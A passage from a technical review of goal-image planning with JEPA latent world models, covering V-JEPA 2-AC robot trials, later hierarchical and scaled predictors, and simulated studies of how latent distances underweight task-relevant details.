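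## Robot trials with V-JEPA 2 goal images

A probe that reads a detail from a latent learns which of the latent's numbers carry the detail and ignores the rest. V-JEPA 2's planner instead compares the goal latent with a predicted latent by adding up the differences across all their numbers. A detail that a probe can read may therefore have no effect on what the robot does.

### Training the action-conditioned model

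Assran and colleagues call the robot version V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". They froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor on Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka Panda by remote control. The Franka is a table-top arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper. They discarded recordings shorter than four seconds, which left about 23,000, with less than 62 hours of video in total. Some show failed attempts, and the model received no information about what the operator was trying to do or whether it worked.

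Each training clip has 16 frames, four per second. The encoder turns each frame separately into a 16-by-16 grid of vectors, each with 1,408 numbers. Droid also records the state of the gripper as seven numbers: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far the fingers are open. The action is the change in these seven numbers from one frame to the next.

A goal latent encodes a single still image, so it can't specify how fast something should be moving or what should happen on the way to the goal. V-JEPA 2 had its clearest lead over other encoders on videos of movement, which a still image can't capture.

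The predictor is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. It receives the latents, gripper states and actions up to frame $k$ and outputs a latent $\hat z_{k+1}$ for the next frame. With $z_k$ for the encoder's latent of frame $k$, training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\lVert \hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\rVert_1+\lVert \tilde z_{3}-z_{3}\rVert_1 .$$

In the last term, the predictor starts from the first frame and predicts two steps ahead, using its own output as the input for the second step. This trains it to handle errors in its own predictions.

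Training on robot data changes only the predictor's weights $\phi$, so the encoder keeps the invariances it learned from internet video. If the encoder drops a detail that matters for handling objects, training the predictor on 62 hours of robot video cannot restore it, and the predictor can only lose more detail.

### Choosing a movement

The planner encodes the goal photograph as $z_g$ and the current camera image as $z_k$. For a candidate action $a$, and with $s_k$ for the gripper's current state, the planning energy is

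$$\mathcal E(a)=\lVert P(a;\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1 .$$

To find an action with low energy, Assran and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a form of guided trial and error:

1. Draw 800 candidate actions at random from a bell curve for each coordinate, and limit each movement to about 13 cm.
2. Let the predictor compute the latent that would follow each candidate, and measure its energy.
3. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest energy, and move and narrow the bell curves to fit them.
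4. Repeat until there have been ten rounds, and use the final average as the action.
5. Carry out the action, take a new camera image and start again.

The search covers only the next action. Assran and colleagues found this sufficient because their tasks are mostly "greedy", meaning each useful movement brings the scene closer to the goal image.

The V-JEPA 2 paper plots the energy over a range of possible movements for one reaching task. The correct movement was 10 cm along one axis, but the energy was lowest at about 5 cm, so the first movement would stop well short. But the planner measures again from the new position, and the gripper came within 4 cm of its goal in all three reaching tasks plotted.

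### Two ways for a detail to drop out of the goal

An encoder that is invariant to the name on a mug gives photographs of Anna's mug and Ben's mug the same goal latent $z_g$, so each action has the same energy whichever photograph is the goal. Any scene that the encoder maps to $z_g$ counts as a perfect match, even one the person would reject.

Suppose instead that the two goal latents are a small distance $\delta$ apart. By the triangle inequality, switching goals changes the energy of any action by at most $\delta$. If one action's energy is lower than another's by more than $2\delta$ for Anna's mug, it is also lower for Ben's, so the name can affect the choice only between actions whose energies differ by at most $2\delta$.

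A detail can also drop out when the encoder records it perfectly. To see how, assume that the name has its own numbers in the latent, marked $d$, and that the rest of the scene uses the others, marked $r$. The L1 distance adds up separate errors, so it splits exactly:

$$\mathcal E(a)=\lVert \hat z_r(a)-z_{g,r}\rVert_1+\lVert \hat z_d(a)-z_{g,d}\rVert_1 .$$

If the predictor outputs the same $\hat z_d$ for every action, the second term is constant. It adds the same amount to the energy of all 800 candidates and doesn't change their order, so the name in the goal photograph has no effect on the planner's choice.

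This is often harmless. The arm can't change a poster on the wall, so the predictor can correctly predict the same poster after every movement. Losing a detail matters when an action changes it in a way that can't be predicted from the current picture. Suppose two white mugs stand on a table with their names facing away from the camera, and the goal photograph shows Anna's mug turned to the front. Turning either mug will reveal a name, but the predictor can't determine which one. If names vary widely in its training data, the prediction that minimizes L1 loss is the median, which is probably a blank mug in both cases. The planner then has no basis for choosing Anna's mug over the other.

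In real latents, one number can encode both the name and the position of the arm. A wrong guess about the name then shifts the arm position at which that number matches the goal, so the name can disturb the movement even though it isn't part of the goal. The overall match, summed across all the numbers, is still best at the correct position as long as most of the numbers that encode position don't also encode the name.

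### What replanning can repair

The planner does not need to forecast an unpredictable event if it can react afterward. For example, when the gripper pushes a cup that could unpredictably slide left or right, the predictor will often be wrong about where it ends up. But the next camera image shows where the cup went, the encoder records it, and the next push can correct the error.

Replanning helps less with the mugs. Suppose the planner turns the left one and the new image shows "Ben". The latent now contains the mismatch, so the energy is higher than it would be with Anna's mug. To correct the mistake, the arm has to put Ben's mug back and then fetch the other one. Putting the mug back takes the scene further from the goal photograph, so a planner that looks one action ahead will not choose that movement. Replanning therefore helps if the mistake is reversible and a single further movement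 can improve the detail.

If the encoder is invariant to the name, taking more pictures doesn't help. Each new image passes through the same encoder, so the name is missing from the current latent as well as from the goal. Holding Ben's mug in front of the camera for longer wouldn't change the energy.

### How much one patch weighs

Between these extremes, a detail may be in both the goal latent and the predictions but have very little effect on the energy. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a frame has 256 patches, the name fills one and the arm covers twenty, and each patch adds 1 to the energy if its content is wrong and 0 if it is right.

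A scene that matches the goal except for the wrong name has an energy of 1. If the arm is in an entirely wrong place, the energy is 40, because twenty patches lack the arm where the goal shows it and another twenty show it where the goal doesn't. An action that gives the correct name but leaves the gripper slightly off, so that three patches differ, has an energy of 3. The planner therefore prefers an action that gives the wrong name but puts the gripper exactly in place, which has an energy of 1.

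Real patches don't contribute equally to the distance. A name may change the vectors of several patches, or only slightly change the vector of its own patch. Researchers can reweight or retrain the distance to give a small detail more influence, but only if the latent contains that detail.

### The trials in two labs

Assran and colleagues tested the model, without further training, on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid. One ordinary colour camera supplied the images. Each lab ran ten trials per task. For comparison, the team fine-tuned Octo on all of Droid. Octo learns to imitate recorded robot movements and can also take a goal image. The table gives success rates in percent.

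| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, average | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 70 | 60 | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 30 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 90 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 80 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 80 | 50 | 65 | 10 |

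So a latent from an encoder trained without robot data can specify where an arm and an object should be, well enough for a planner to put them there most of the time. But the success rates are rough because each average comes from 20 trials, and 13 successes (65 percent) are compatible with a true rate between about 41 and 85 percent. Pick-and-place also succeeded more often than grasping, although it includes a grasp. Either the grasping trials had harder starting positions, or the extra goal images helped, or part of the difference is chance.

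For pick-and-place, a person supplied three photographs instead of one. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second the object near its destination, and the third the object in place. The planner worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four, switching between them automatically. The photographs and the schedule therefore supplied part of the plan.

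The box was harder to grasp because the fingers had to be open wide enough to fit around it. The gripper opening takes up very little of the image, and the energy compares only the image latents, not the recorded gripper state, so the low weight of small details may have contributed to the failures with the box. Assran and colleagues attribute the differences between objects to imprecise actions combined with each object's particular difficulties. They didn't measure how much the fingers affect the energy.

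To see what the latents contain, the team trained a separate network to turn them back into pictures. The arm, the cup and the other main objects were recognisable, but the background was blurred. The team attributes the blur partly to the network's small size. The network was also trained with squared error to output a single picture, so it would blur any detail it couldn't determine from the latents. When the team decoded the predictor's forecasts, the arm moved, the shelf and other untouched objects stayed unchanged, and the cup followed the gripper only if the fingers were closed. By the last frame, the predicted cup was slightly lower than the real one. These pictures confirm that the latents contain information about the cup, but can't show whether that includes the print on it.

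### A quantity missing from the photograph

The robots were also sensitive to camera position. The model did not receive this position as input, so it had to infer from the image which way the arm would move in response to a command. In many camera views the robot's base is out of the frame, so the image doesn't determine that direction.

Assran and colleagues measured the resulting error by recording 201 random steps of the arm from each of several camera positions. For every pair of successive images, they computed the action with the lowest energy and compared it with the real one. The average error was about 1.6 cm, for movements of roughly 5 cm. Most of the error was a rotation of the computed actions relative to the real ones, and the angle grew almost in proportion to how far the camera had been moved around the table. For the trials, the team tried different camera positions by hand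 and chose one that worked well.

The task depends on the direction of the arm's axes, but the context doesn't determine it, so it is both relevant and unpredictable. The photograph never contained this information, so neither the encoder nor the predictor dropped it, and the problem needs a different fix. A robot can make a few random movements, compare them with what the model infers, and rotate all later commands to correct the difference. Assran and colleagues describe this calibration but didn't use it in their experiments. In the reaching trials, replanning was enough, since each new image showed whether the arm had moved closer.

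### Why the comparison with a video model doesn't settle the matter

If dropping unpredictable detail helps a planner, a model that keeps such detail should do worse. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they fine-tuned on Droid to respond to actions. Both systems planned by the same method in the second lab, and each measured the distance to the goal in its own latents. The success rates are again in percent.

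| Model | Candidates per round | Time per action | Reach | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Place cup | Place box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | 80 | 4 minutes | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 | 16 seconds | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Cosmos had only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC because generating video is slow. It needed 0.3 seconds per candidate, 150 times as long as V-JEPA 2-AC's 0.002 seconds. The speed of predicting latents is a real advantage, since a robot has limited time to plan, but it would remain even if the V-JEPA 2 encoder kept every detail.

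The models also differ in other ways, any of which could explain part of the gap. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, was trained on 20 million hours of video, and generates its output by removing noise from a random start. The team also had to adjust its training settings to make it use the current image properly. The two models tied on grasping the box. To isolate the effect of invariance, one would train two encoders of the same size on the same video, one to predict latents and one to predict pixels, and give both the same predictor and search. The V-JEPA 2 robot trials did not include this experiment.

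### One goal image instead of three

Several teams tested V-JEPA 2-AC or its successors on real robots in 2026, mostly without the intermediate goal images. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) follows the original set-up on a Franka arm but gives the planner only the final goal image. The single-level planner failed in all 50 pick-and-place trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. It opened or closed drawers in 30 percent of trials, mainly those where a straight push or pull was enough.

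The failures seem to come from the search. To put a cup on the other side of the table, the arm has to go to the cup first, which may make the image less like the goal. The paper adds a second predictor that looks further ahead at each step, trained on stretches of robot video up to four seconds long. The original planner uses its predictions as intermediate goals. With the same lower-level architecture and data, success rose from 0 to 70 percent for the cup, from 0 to 60 percent for the box, and from 30 to 70 percent for drawers. The latents must therefore have already held enough information for most of these tasks.

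He, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence from a different arm, the B601-RS, in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*. They fine-tuned V-JEPA 2-AC on 180 demonstrations and tested it on six tasks with goal images, running 20 trials of each. The planner stacked cups in 13 trials. It succeeded in 3 trials when the arm had to move a cup that blocked a drawer before opening the drawer, and in 1 when the arm had to take a cube out of a closed drawer. Over all six tasks, it succeeded in 24 of 120 trials.

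Their own system adds upper levels that propose intermediate goals. These levels learn from the robot's attempts where the planner below ends up when it pursues each goal. Practice raised the total number of successes from 26 to 64. The encoder and the predictor of single movements stayed frozen during practice, so the 38 additional successes can't come from better latents. He and colleagues describe the drawer tasks as detours that latent distance misjudges. A closed drawer with a cup in front of it can look almost like the goal while being several steps away.

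Generated intermediate goals may lose detail that a photograph keeps. In the hierarchical planner, the lower level plans toward a latent predicted by the upper level, whose predictor is also trained with an L1 loss. If the final photograph shows a name that the current image doesn't reveal, the intermediate goal probably contains the median prediction instead of the name. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* attributes most of the remaining failures to errors in judging depth and to near misses, and suggests that coarse intermediate goals can lose details that the lower level needs.

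### A larger predictor on the same encoder

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Mila, a Montreal research institute, changed the predictor instead of the search. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot activity from 12 kinds of robot. All the predictors use the frozen encoder of V-JEPA 2.1, the version whose loss also covers visible patches. The energy is again the L1 distance to the latent of a single final goal image, but the search looks five steps ahead.

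The models were run on a Franka arm, and every episode was judged by hand. The table gives success rates in percent for selected sizes.

| Predictor size | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| 300 million | 37 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 billion | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| 4 billion | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 67 | 50 | 27 |

The paper reports 30 episodes per model and task, but a rate of 2 percent would require at least about 50. The trend is clear for grasping and lifting and weak for pick-and-place. These rates aren't comparable with the 80 and 65 percent in the original trials, which gave the planner three goal photographs.

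All the predictors share one encoder, so the goal latent for a given photograph is the same for all of them. Any improvement in the larger predictors therefore comes from better predicting how actions change what the encoder records. Zholus and colleagues report that the small models struggled mainly with controlling the gripper. In tasks that involved moving an object, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

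A simulated task from the same paper nearly reproduces the predictor-side loss derived above. The robot must push a bag of flour across a kitchen counter. The arm's pose is the same at the start and in the goal image, so only the bag's position differs. If the predictor leaves the bag in place after every action, the bag adds the same amount to every plan's distance from the goal, and the best plan is to keep still. No model moved the bag towards its target until training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, beyond which models of several sizes began to succeed. The goal latent contained the bag's position throughout, but that position could guide the arm only once the predictor had learned that pushing moves the bag.

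Details finer than a bag of flour would still be hard to pick out. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to their prediction errors and estimated that, with their first training recipe, the error on unseen Droid scenes levels off at about 0.2 per latent number, averaged over nine predicted steps. They normalise each patch's vector so that its numbers have a variance of 1. Two unrelated patches then differ by about 1.1 per number, so replacing one patch out of 300 with unrelated content changes the average by less than 0.004, a fiftieth of the prediction error. This calculation is rough, because much of the error is the same for all candidate actions and cancels when the planner compares them, and predictions over five steps are more accurate than over nine. But even a small remaining error could hide a detail such as a name.

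Designers can also remove details from the goal by hand. Zholus and colleagues gave the predictor images from a second camera on the real robot's wrist, but set the weight of this view in the energy to zero. Anything in the goal that only the wrist camera shows therefore does not directly affect the choice of action.

The choice of encoder also mattered. Zholus and colleagues began with the V-JEPA 2 encoder, but the larger predictors often collapsed, and adding data made training unstable. With V-JEPA 2.1, training scaled smoothly. The two encoders are about equally good at classifying images and videos, but V-JEPA 2.1 is much better at estimating depth and outlining objects. The team infers from this that precise information about each patch matters most for a robot's world model, perhaps more than an understanding of physics. They call this a hypothesis because the encoders also differ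 in size and training data. If it is right, classification scores are a poor guide to whether an encoder can specify a goal, which is consistent with the earlier 20-point improvement in grasping with V-JEPA 2.1.

### What counted as success

All these trials scored the arm and the objects by position and contact. In the original trials, the gripper had to reach a point, hold an object, carry it without dropping it or put it where the photograph showed it. Assran and colleagues varied conditions such as the object's location and the arm's starting pose between trials. Zholus and colleagues counted a pick-and-place episode as a success if the object ended up at the target, no matter how many times the robot had dropped it on the way. Those drops would matter if the object were a china cup, but a photograph of the final scene can't specify that the robot must not drop it on the way.

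No trial varied an unpredictable detail that mattered to the goal. No two goal photographs differed only in the print on a cup, and no trial required the robot to choose the right mug from several that looked alike. An encoder that had lost all print could therefore have achieved the same scores. The failures don't show whether the encoder kept print either, because the robot failed at grips and detours that would be just as hard with blank cups.

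A test could start without moving the arm. Researchers could photograph Anna's mug and Ben's mug in the same place, encode both pictures, and compare the distance between the latents with the distance for two photographs of Anna's mug taken a minute apart. If the distances are about the same, the encoder has almost entirely discarded the name. If the latents for the two mugs are clearly further apart, the next step is to put both mugs on the table with their names visible, use the predictor to forecast the result of moving each one, and check whether the forecasts differ in the name. Zholus and colleagues have released their models and robot code, so other labs could run the same comparison on a real arm and count how often it brings the right mug.

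## Simulated planning: details that are encoded but barely affect the distance

When a planner chooses the wrong movement for a real robot arm, it is hard to tell whether the encoder lost a detail, the predictor got it wrong, or the distance gave it too little weight. In a simulator, researchers know the true position of every object and can replay any movement exactly, so they can check each possibility separately.

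### LeWorldModel as a planner

Most of these studies use LeWorldModel, the model that lost the ball in Pong. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, designed it for planning towards goal images. It has about 15 million parameters and turns each image into a single vector of 192 numbers. The encoder and predictor learn together from recorded movements, without a stop-gradient, by minimising

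$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

SIGReg, its Gaussian regulariser, projects a batch of latents $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a standard bell curve.

LeWorldModel's planner uses the cross-entropy method, like V-JEPA 2's, but its energy is the squared distance between the goal latent and the latent at the end of an imagined sequence, usually 25 movements long. Planning takes less than a second, which is up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which plans with features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. LeWorldModel also succeeded more often than DINO-WM on Push-T, where a disk must push a T-shaped block into place, but less often in a two-room navigation task.

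A small nonlinear probe could read the block's location and angle from the latents, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.990 with the true values. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the gap between the predicted and observed latents rose sharply, but when it changed colour, the gap did not grow significantly in any of three environments. This test can't show whether colour is missing from the latent or just has little effect on it. Either way, the distance would be a poor guide for someone who wanted the red cube instead of the blue one.

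### Why a probe can read what the distance misses

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) measured how well a linear probe could recover the task state from the latents, and separately how well distances between latents matched distances between states. For the second measurement, they took pairs of images and compared the squared distance between the latents with the squared distance between the true task states, such as the positions and angles of the disk and the block. On Push-T, the probe explained 92 percent of the variance in the state, on average, but the rank correlation between the distances was only 0.13. In a task where an arm moves a cube, the probe explained about 99 percent of the variance in the cube's position, and the correlation was 0.00.

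This happens because a probe can amplify a weak signal, which a fixed distance can't do. On average, each direction in the latent contributes twice its variance to the squared distance between two random latents. Hu and colleagues call this contribution the direction's metric leverage. Suppose the block's position lies along a direction with variance 0.01, and the grain of the table along one with variance 1. A probe can multiply the position signal by ten and read the position exactly, but the grain still contributes a hundred times as much to the squared distance.

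Their proof uses a latent with $d_z$ independent Gaussian directions, of which $d_q$ hold the task state. The state directions have variance $\alpha^2$ and the others have variance 1. A linear probe recovers the state perfectly for any $\alpha$ above zero, but the correlation between the two squared distances is

$$\rho=\alpha^2\sqrt{\frac{d_q}{d_z-d_q+\alpha^4d_q}} .$$

If six of 192 directions hold the state and $\alpha=0.1$, the correlation is 0.002. Even at $\alpha=1$, where every direction has the same weight, it is only 0.18, because the other 186 directions make up most of the distance. LeWorldModel's regulariser pushes the latents towards this equal weighting, and Push-T's state has six numbers, so the measured correlation of 0.13 on that task is not surprising. But the formula is only a rough guide to real latents. It gives 0.10 for the two-room task, where the measured correlation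 was 0.41.

### SCALE: making the distance follow the task state

Their remedy, SCALE, adds a third term to LeWorldModel's training loss. At each step, the program draws 4,096 pairs of images, half from within the same short clip and half from different recordings. For pair $k$, let $\tilde x_k$ be the squared latent distance and $\tilde y_k$ the squared distance between the true states, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The new term is one minus their correlation:

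$$\mathcal L_{\text{corr}}=1-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde x_k\,\tilde y_k .$$

Training needs the true states, which the simulator supplies. Planning needs only images and takes no longer than before.

The team also trained a control model with the same labels to test whether the true states would help in any form. Its extra loss measures how well a small network can predict the state from the latent, as a probe does, but doesn't involve distances. The table gives the rank correlations and the success rates in percent, averaged over five search budgets.

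| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, control | Correlation, SCALE | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, control | Success, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| Two rooms | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 83.4 |

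SCALE improved planning on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. With a second search method, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points. The control made the state easier to read but hardly changed the distances, and it did worse than SCALE on four of the five tasks.

The gains are small compared with the change in the correlations. LeWorldModel already solved 64 percent of cube trials even though its correlation was zero. One likely reason is that the correlation covers pairs of images from across the data, whereas the planner only has to rank outcomes for goals 25 movements away. Prediction errors also affect success. DINO-WM's distances follow the state well on Push-T (a correlation of 0.70), but its predictions were much less accurate there and it succeeded in only 51.7 percent of trials.

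### The arm outweighs the object

The previous section used a made-up example in which an arm covered twenty patches and a name covered one. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured a real imbalance of this kind in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, using nine simulated arm tasks from Meta-World. They placed the hand and the object independently. A 5 cm error in the hand's position alone raised the energy 2.6 to 14 times as much as an error in the object's position alone that was large enough to fail the task.

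A planner that minimizes such an energy tends to match the arm's pose and leave the object where it is. Better prediction would not have helped, because the search still solved none of 72 episodes with objects when the team replaced the predictor with the simulator, which made every forecast exact.

V-JEPA 2's features have the same bias, and so do features from three other encoders and the raw pixels. The bias arises because the arm fills more of the picture than the object does. Discarded detail can't explain it, because raw pixels leave nothing out and a linear probe could locate the object from the same frozen features.

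Changing the target helped even though the energy stayed the same. When the planner aimed at a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, it solved 65 of the 72 episodes. Over so few steps, an arm that follows the recorded poses also moves the object as in the recording. This works only if a recording already exists of the object moving along a suitable route.

### Training on the quantities that decide success

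Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, use a simulated task's exact definition of success to decide what the latent must contain. In their cube-stacking task, the hand has to end within 2 cm of its goal position and the cubes within 4 cm of theirs. A linear probe misjudged the hand's position by a median of 3.2 cm on LeWorldModel's latents and 4.0 cm on features from a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. Both encode the hand's position, but too coarsely for the task, at least when it is read with a linear probe.

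They add a loss that trains one linear layer to read these quantities from both the encoder's latent and the predictor's. Using the same layer for both matters because the energy compares a predicted latent with an encoded one. They discard the layer after training, so the planner works as before.

The hand error fell to 0.14 cm when the loss covered the hand alone. When the loss covered every quantity in the success criterion, success rose from 91.5 to 95.0 percent on Push-T and from 30.1 to 35.2 percent on stacking. On the cube task, where the criterion contains only the cube's position, a loss on that position raised success from 68.5 to 71.9 percent. A coffee-machine task improved by 3.9 points when the loss covered only the coffee pod, but not when it also covered the hand. Each result comes from one training run, tested on 2,000 trials.

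Emphasising one detail can make another count for less in the distance. Some stacking trials require only a hand movement, and others require carrying a cube. A loss for the hand alone raised success on the hand-only trials by 5.9 points and lowered it on the cube-carrying trials by 8.2. A loss for the cubes alone lowered success on the hand-only trials by 7.9 points and raised it on the cube-carrying trials by 6.8. The cube loss also made the hand's position easier for a probe to read, so anyone relying on the probe would have expected the hand-only trials to improve.

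Like Pendharkar's reward labels, SCALE and this loss require someone to say in advance what matters. Positions are easy to list in a simulator. The designer could also list the print on a mug, but only if they thought of it.

### A goal on the other side of a wall

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, studied a failure that giving the object more weight would not fully fix. They used a frozen I-JEPA encoder and trained a predictor on random movements of a ball in two environments. DotWall has two rooms separated by a wall with one doorway, and PointMaze is a U-shaped corridor.

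They first tested the distance without the predictor, by drawing the ball at every legal position and measuring how far each picture's latent was from the goal latent. The distance was a useful guide near the goal, but it could also be low just across the wall, where the picture looks much like the goal even though the ball has a long way to travel. To get through the doorway, the ball may first have to move to places where the distance is higher. If the imagined sequence ends before the distance falls again, the planner rejects the only route that works.

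Planning with the raw distance succeeded in 27 of 50 DotWall trials. It succeeded in 21 of 25 when the ball started in the goal's room, but only 6 of 25 when the ball started in the other room.

Their remedy is an adapter, a small network that transforms each patch's vector before the planner measures the distance. At first it changes nothing. It then learns from the planner's own attempts:

1. Start the ball close to the goal, where the raw distance works, and record what happens.
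2. In each successful run, take pairs of images and train the adapter to give the later one a lower distance to the goal. Remove loops first, because a ball that wanders back has made no progress.
3. Rank images from failed runs by how close their latents are to those of successful routes, and train on these pairs too.
4. Start the ball from a wider area, use the improved distance to plan, and repeat.

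The loss is $\max\{0,\,m+c(l)-c(e)\}$, where $e$ is an earlier image, $l$ is a later image, $m$ is a margin and $c$ is the adapted distance to the goal. The loss is zero when the later image is closer to the goal than the earlier one by at least the margin. In DotWall, the starting area grew in eight stages and the planner made 6,121 attempts. The adapter never received the length of the shortest route.

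| Trials with unfamiliar goals | Raw distance | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 (54%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| DotWall, same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DotWall, opposite room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 (82%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| PointMaze, no detour needed | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

The adapter also partly transferred to DotWall layouts with the wall and doorway in new places. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the raw distance correctly identified the one with the shorter route 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the adapted distance did so 77.1 percent of the time. The team ran no planning trials on the new layouts.

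### Why this is not a lost detail

The encoder and predictor stayed the same throughout, and the adapter takes only latents as input. A network can't recover information that its input lacks, so the latents must already have contained the information the better distance relies on.

The goal image also contained enough information. It showed where the ball should end up, and its latent was a good enough target once the planner had a better way to measure progress towards it. The number of movements needed to get from one position to another depends on what lies between them, which a distance based on visual similarity doesn't measure. Even if the distance depended only on the ball's position, it would still be small when the ball was just across the wall from the goal.

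*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested almost exactly this with LeWorldModel in the two-room task. A linear probe explained 99 percent of the variance in the agent's position, but beyond a certain distance from the goal, the latent distance stopped rising and then fell, so moving away from the goal could lower the energy. With goals 100 steps away, the planner succeeded in 26 percent of trials. Success rose to 88 percent when Singh replaced the latent distance with the distance between positions read out by the probe, and to 98 percent with a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images.

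The improvement to 88 percent came from giving position its full weight. The learned cost estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the probe, but it was 24 percent higher for pairs of positions with the wall between them. This sensitivity to the wall probably explains the last ten points, although they amount to only five trials. On the original LeWorldModel weights, whose predictions were less accurate, the order reversed, with the probe's distance reaching 70 percent and the learned cost only 34, even though Singh had trained this version of the learned cost on imagined latents as well as real ones. Singh attributes the gap to the predictor, whose imagined latents drift from those of real images. A linear probe is less affected by this drift than the nonlinear network behind the learned cost.

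The DotWall adapter may likewise have corrected two faults. It solved four more of the trials in which the ball and the goal were in the same room, and in those trials the route through the doorway was not the problem.

Other studies also attribute planning failures to the distance. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that even with the real simulator, a planner's success rate fell from 92 to 41 percent when the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead and the imagined sequence stayed at five steps. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), most of the planners tested on the two-room task succeeded almost every time once they had a learned estimate of the remaining cost, despite searching in very different ways.

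Nearby targets also help here. Sakib and colleagues link recorded images into a graph, find the shortest path through it to the goal, and use LeWorldModel to plan toward an image a few moves ahead on that path. For goals 200 steps away in a maze, this raised the success rate from 13 to 85 percent with the same encoder and predictor.

### A prediction that matches no possible future

The energy can also be misleading when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose the goal is at position 0. One action ends at 0 or −4 with equal probability, and another always ends at −1. A predictor trained with squared error outputs the average, −2, for the first action, although the ball never ends up there. The second action looks better because −1 is closer to 0, but only the first can reach the goal. This is the reverse of the earlier example with two pushes, where averaging made a bad action look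 good.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, propose scoring an action by how likely it makes the goal. Their model, S-JEPA, learns to remove noise. In training, the program mixes the latent of the true future with random noise, and the predictor has to restore the clean latent from the noisy one, the current scene and the actions. For planning, the program adds noise to the goal latent $g$ and measures how well the predictor restores it under each candidate action $a$:

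$$E(a)=\sum_{\tau}\lambda_\tau\,\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\bigl\lVert f(g_\tau,\tau\mid c,a)-g\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $c$ the current scene, $g_\tau$ the goal latent at noise level $\tau$, $\epsilon$ the random noise and $\lambda_\tau$ a weight. With the right weights over all noise levels, this error bounds the goal's negative log-probability from above, up to a constant.

In the example, a little noise moves the goal slightly away from 0. With the uncertain action, the ball ends at 0 or −4. The noisy goal is near 0, so the predictor restores 0, with no error. With the other action, the predictor can only output −1, with a squared error of 1, so the uncertain action scores better. If there is so much noise that the goal is unrecognisable, the best prediction is again the mean, and the errors are 4 for the uncertain action and 1 for the other. The usual latent distance is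 therefore the special case with maximum noise.

The team tested this on a wall with two identical-looking door slots, only one of which was open in each trial. The goal lay just behind the wall, between the slots. S-JEPA succeeded in 86 percent of trials, compared with 42 percent for the same predictor with the usual distance and 38 percent for DINO-WM. The advantage depended on uncertainty about which slot was open. S-JEPA did no better than the predictor with the usual distance when the same slot was always open, but led it by 44 points when each slot was open half the time.

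The S-JEPA experiments also used a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder on CALVIN, a simulated table-top environment with a Franka arm. From goal images, S-JEPA completed 46 percent of 1,011 tasks, and a predictor trained to give a single answer completed 27 percent. S-JEPA's predictor with the usual distance completed 32 percent, so most of the gain came from the new score. When both predictors were trained to predict two seconds ahead instead of half a second, S-JEPA completed 57 percent and the single-answer predictor 31 percent. On a real arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials and the single-answer predictor 60.

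Typed instructions worked better still, succeeding 63 percent of the time on CALVIN and in 94 of 100 trials on the real arm. The model turns an instruction into a goal latent that it predicts is reachable from the current scene. Hu and colleagues suggest that a photograph does worse because it also specifies details that the planner can't affect within its planning horizon.

A likelihood can't supply information the model lacks. For the two mugs whose names face away from the camera, S-JEPA could at best learn that turning either one has an even chance of revealing Anna's name. That would favor turning a mug over leaving both alone, but it wouldn't show which mug is Anna's.

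### Latents that keep the pixels

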